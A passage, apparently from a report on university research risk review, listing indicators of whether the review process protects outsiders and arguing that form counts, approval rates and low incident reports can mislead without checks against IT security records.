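| Conditions kept | Someone outside the team confirms nearly all of them from logs, code or papers |
| Changes to plans | Independent readers who compare the plans before and after review find changes that reduce a named risk |
| Problems missed | A close look at unflagged projects with worrying descriptions finds few serious risks |
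| Who noticed incidents | The team or the university's monitoring found most of them before outsiders did |
| Time to notify owners | Hours or days |
| Withheld material | The university reconsiders it on the promised date and releases what no longer needs protection |
| Burden | The panel meets its deadlines, and harmless projects rarely wait long |

Counting completed forms, training attendance or committee meetings does not show whether outsiders are safer. Surveying researchers' opinions of the review, as Stanford did for the ESR, does not show this either. A high approval rate could mean that researchers plan well or that the panel approves everything.

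A low number of reported incidents may mean that laboratories are safe or that students are afraid to report. IT security can help to tell which by comparing the reports with its own alarms. If IT security recorded ten contacts with outside addresses in a year and the laboratories reported two, the university should first find out why nobody reported the other eight.
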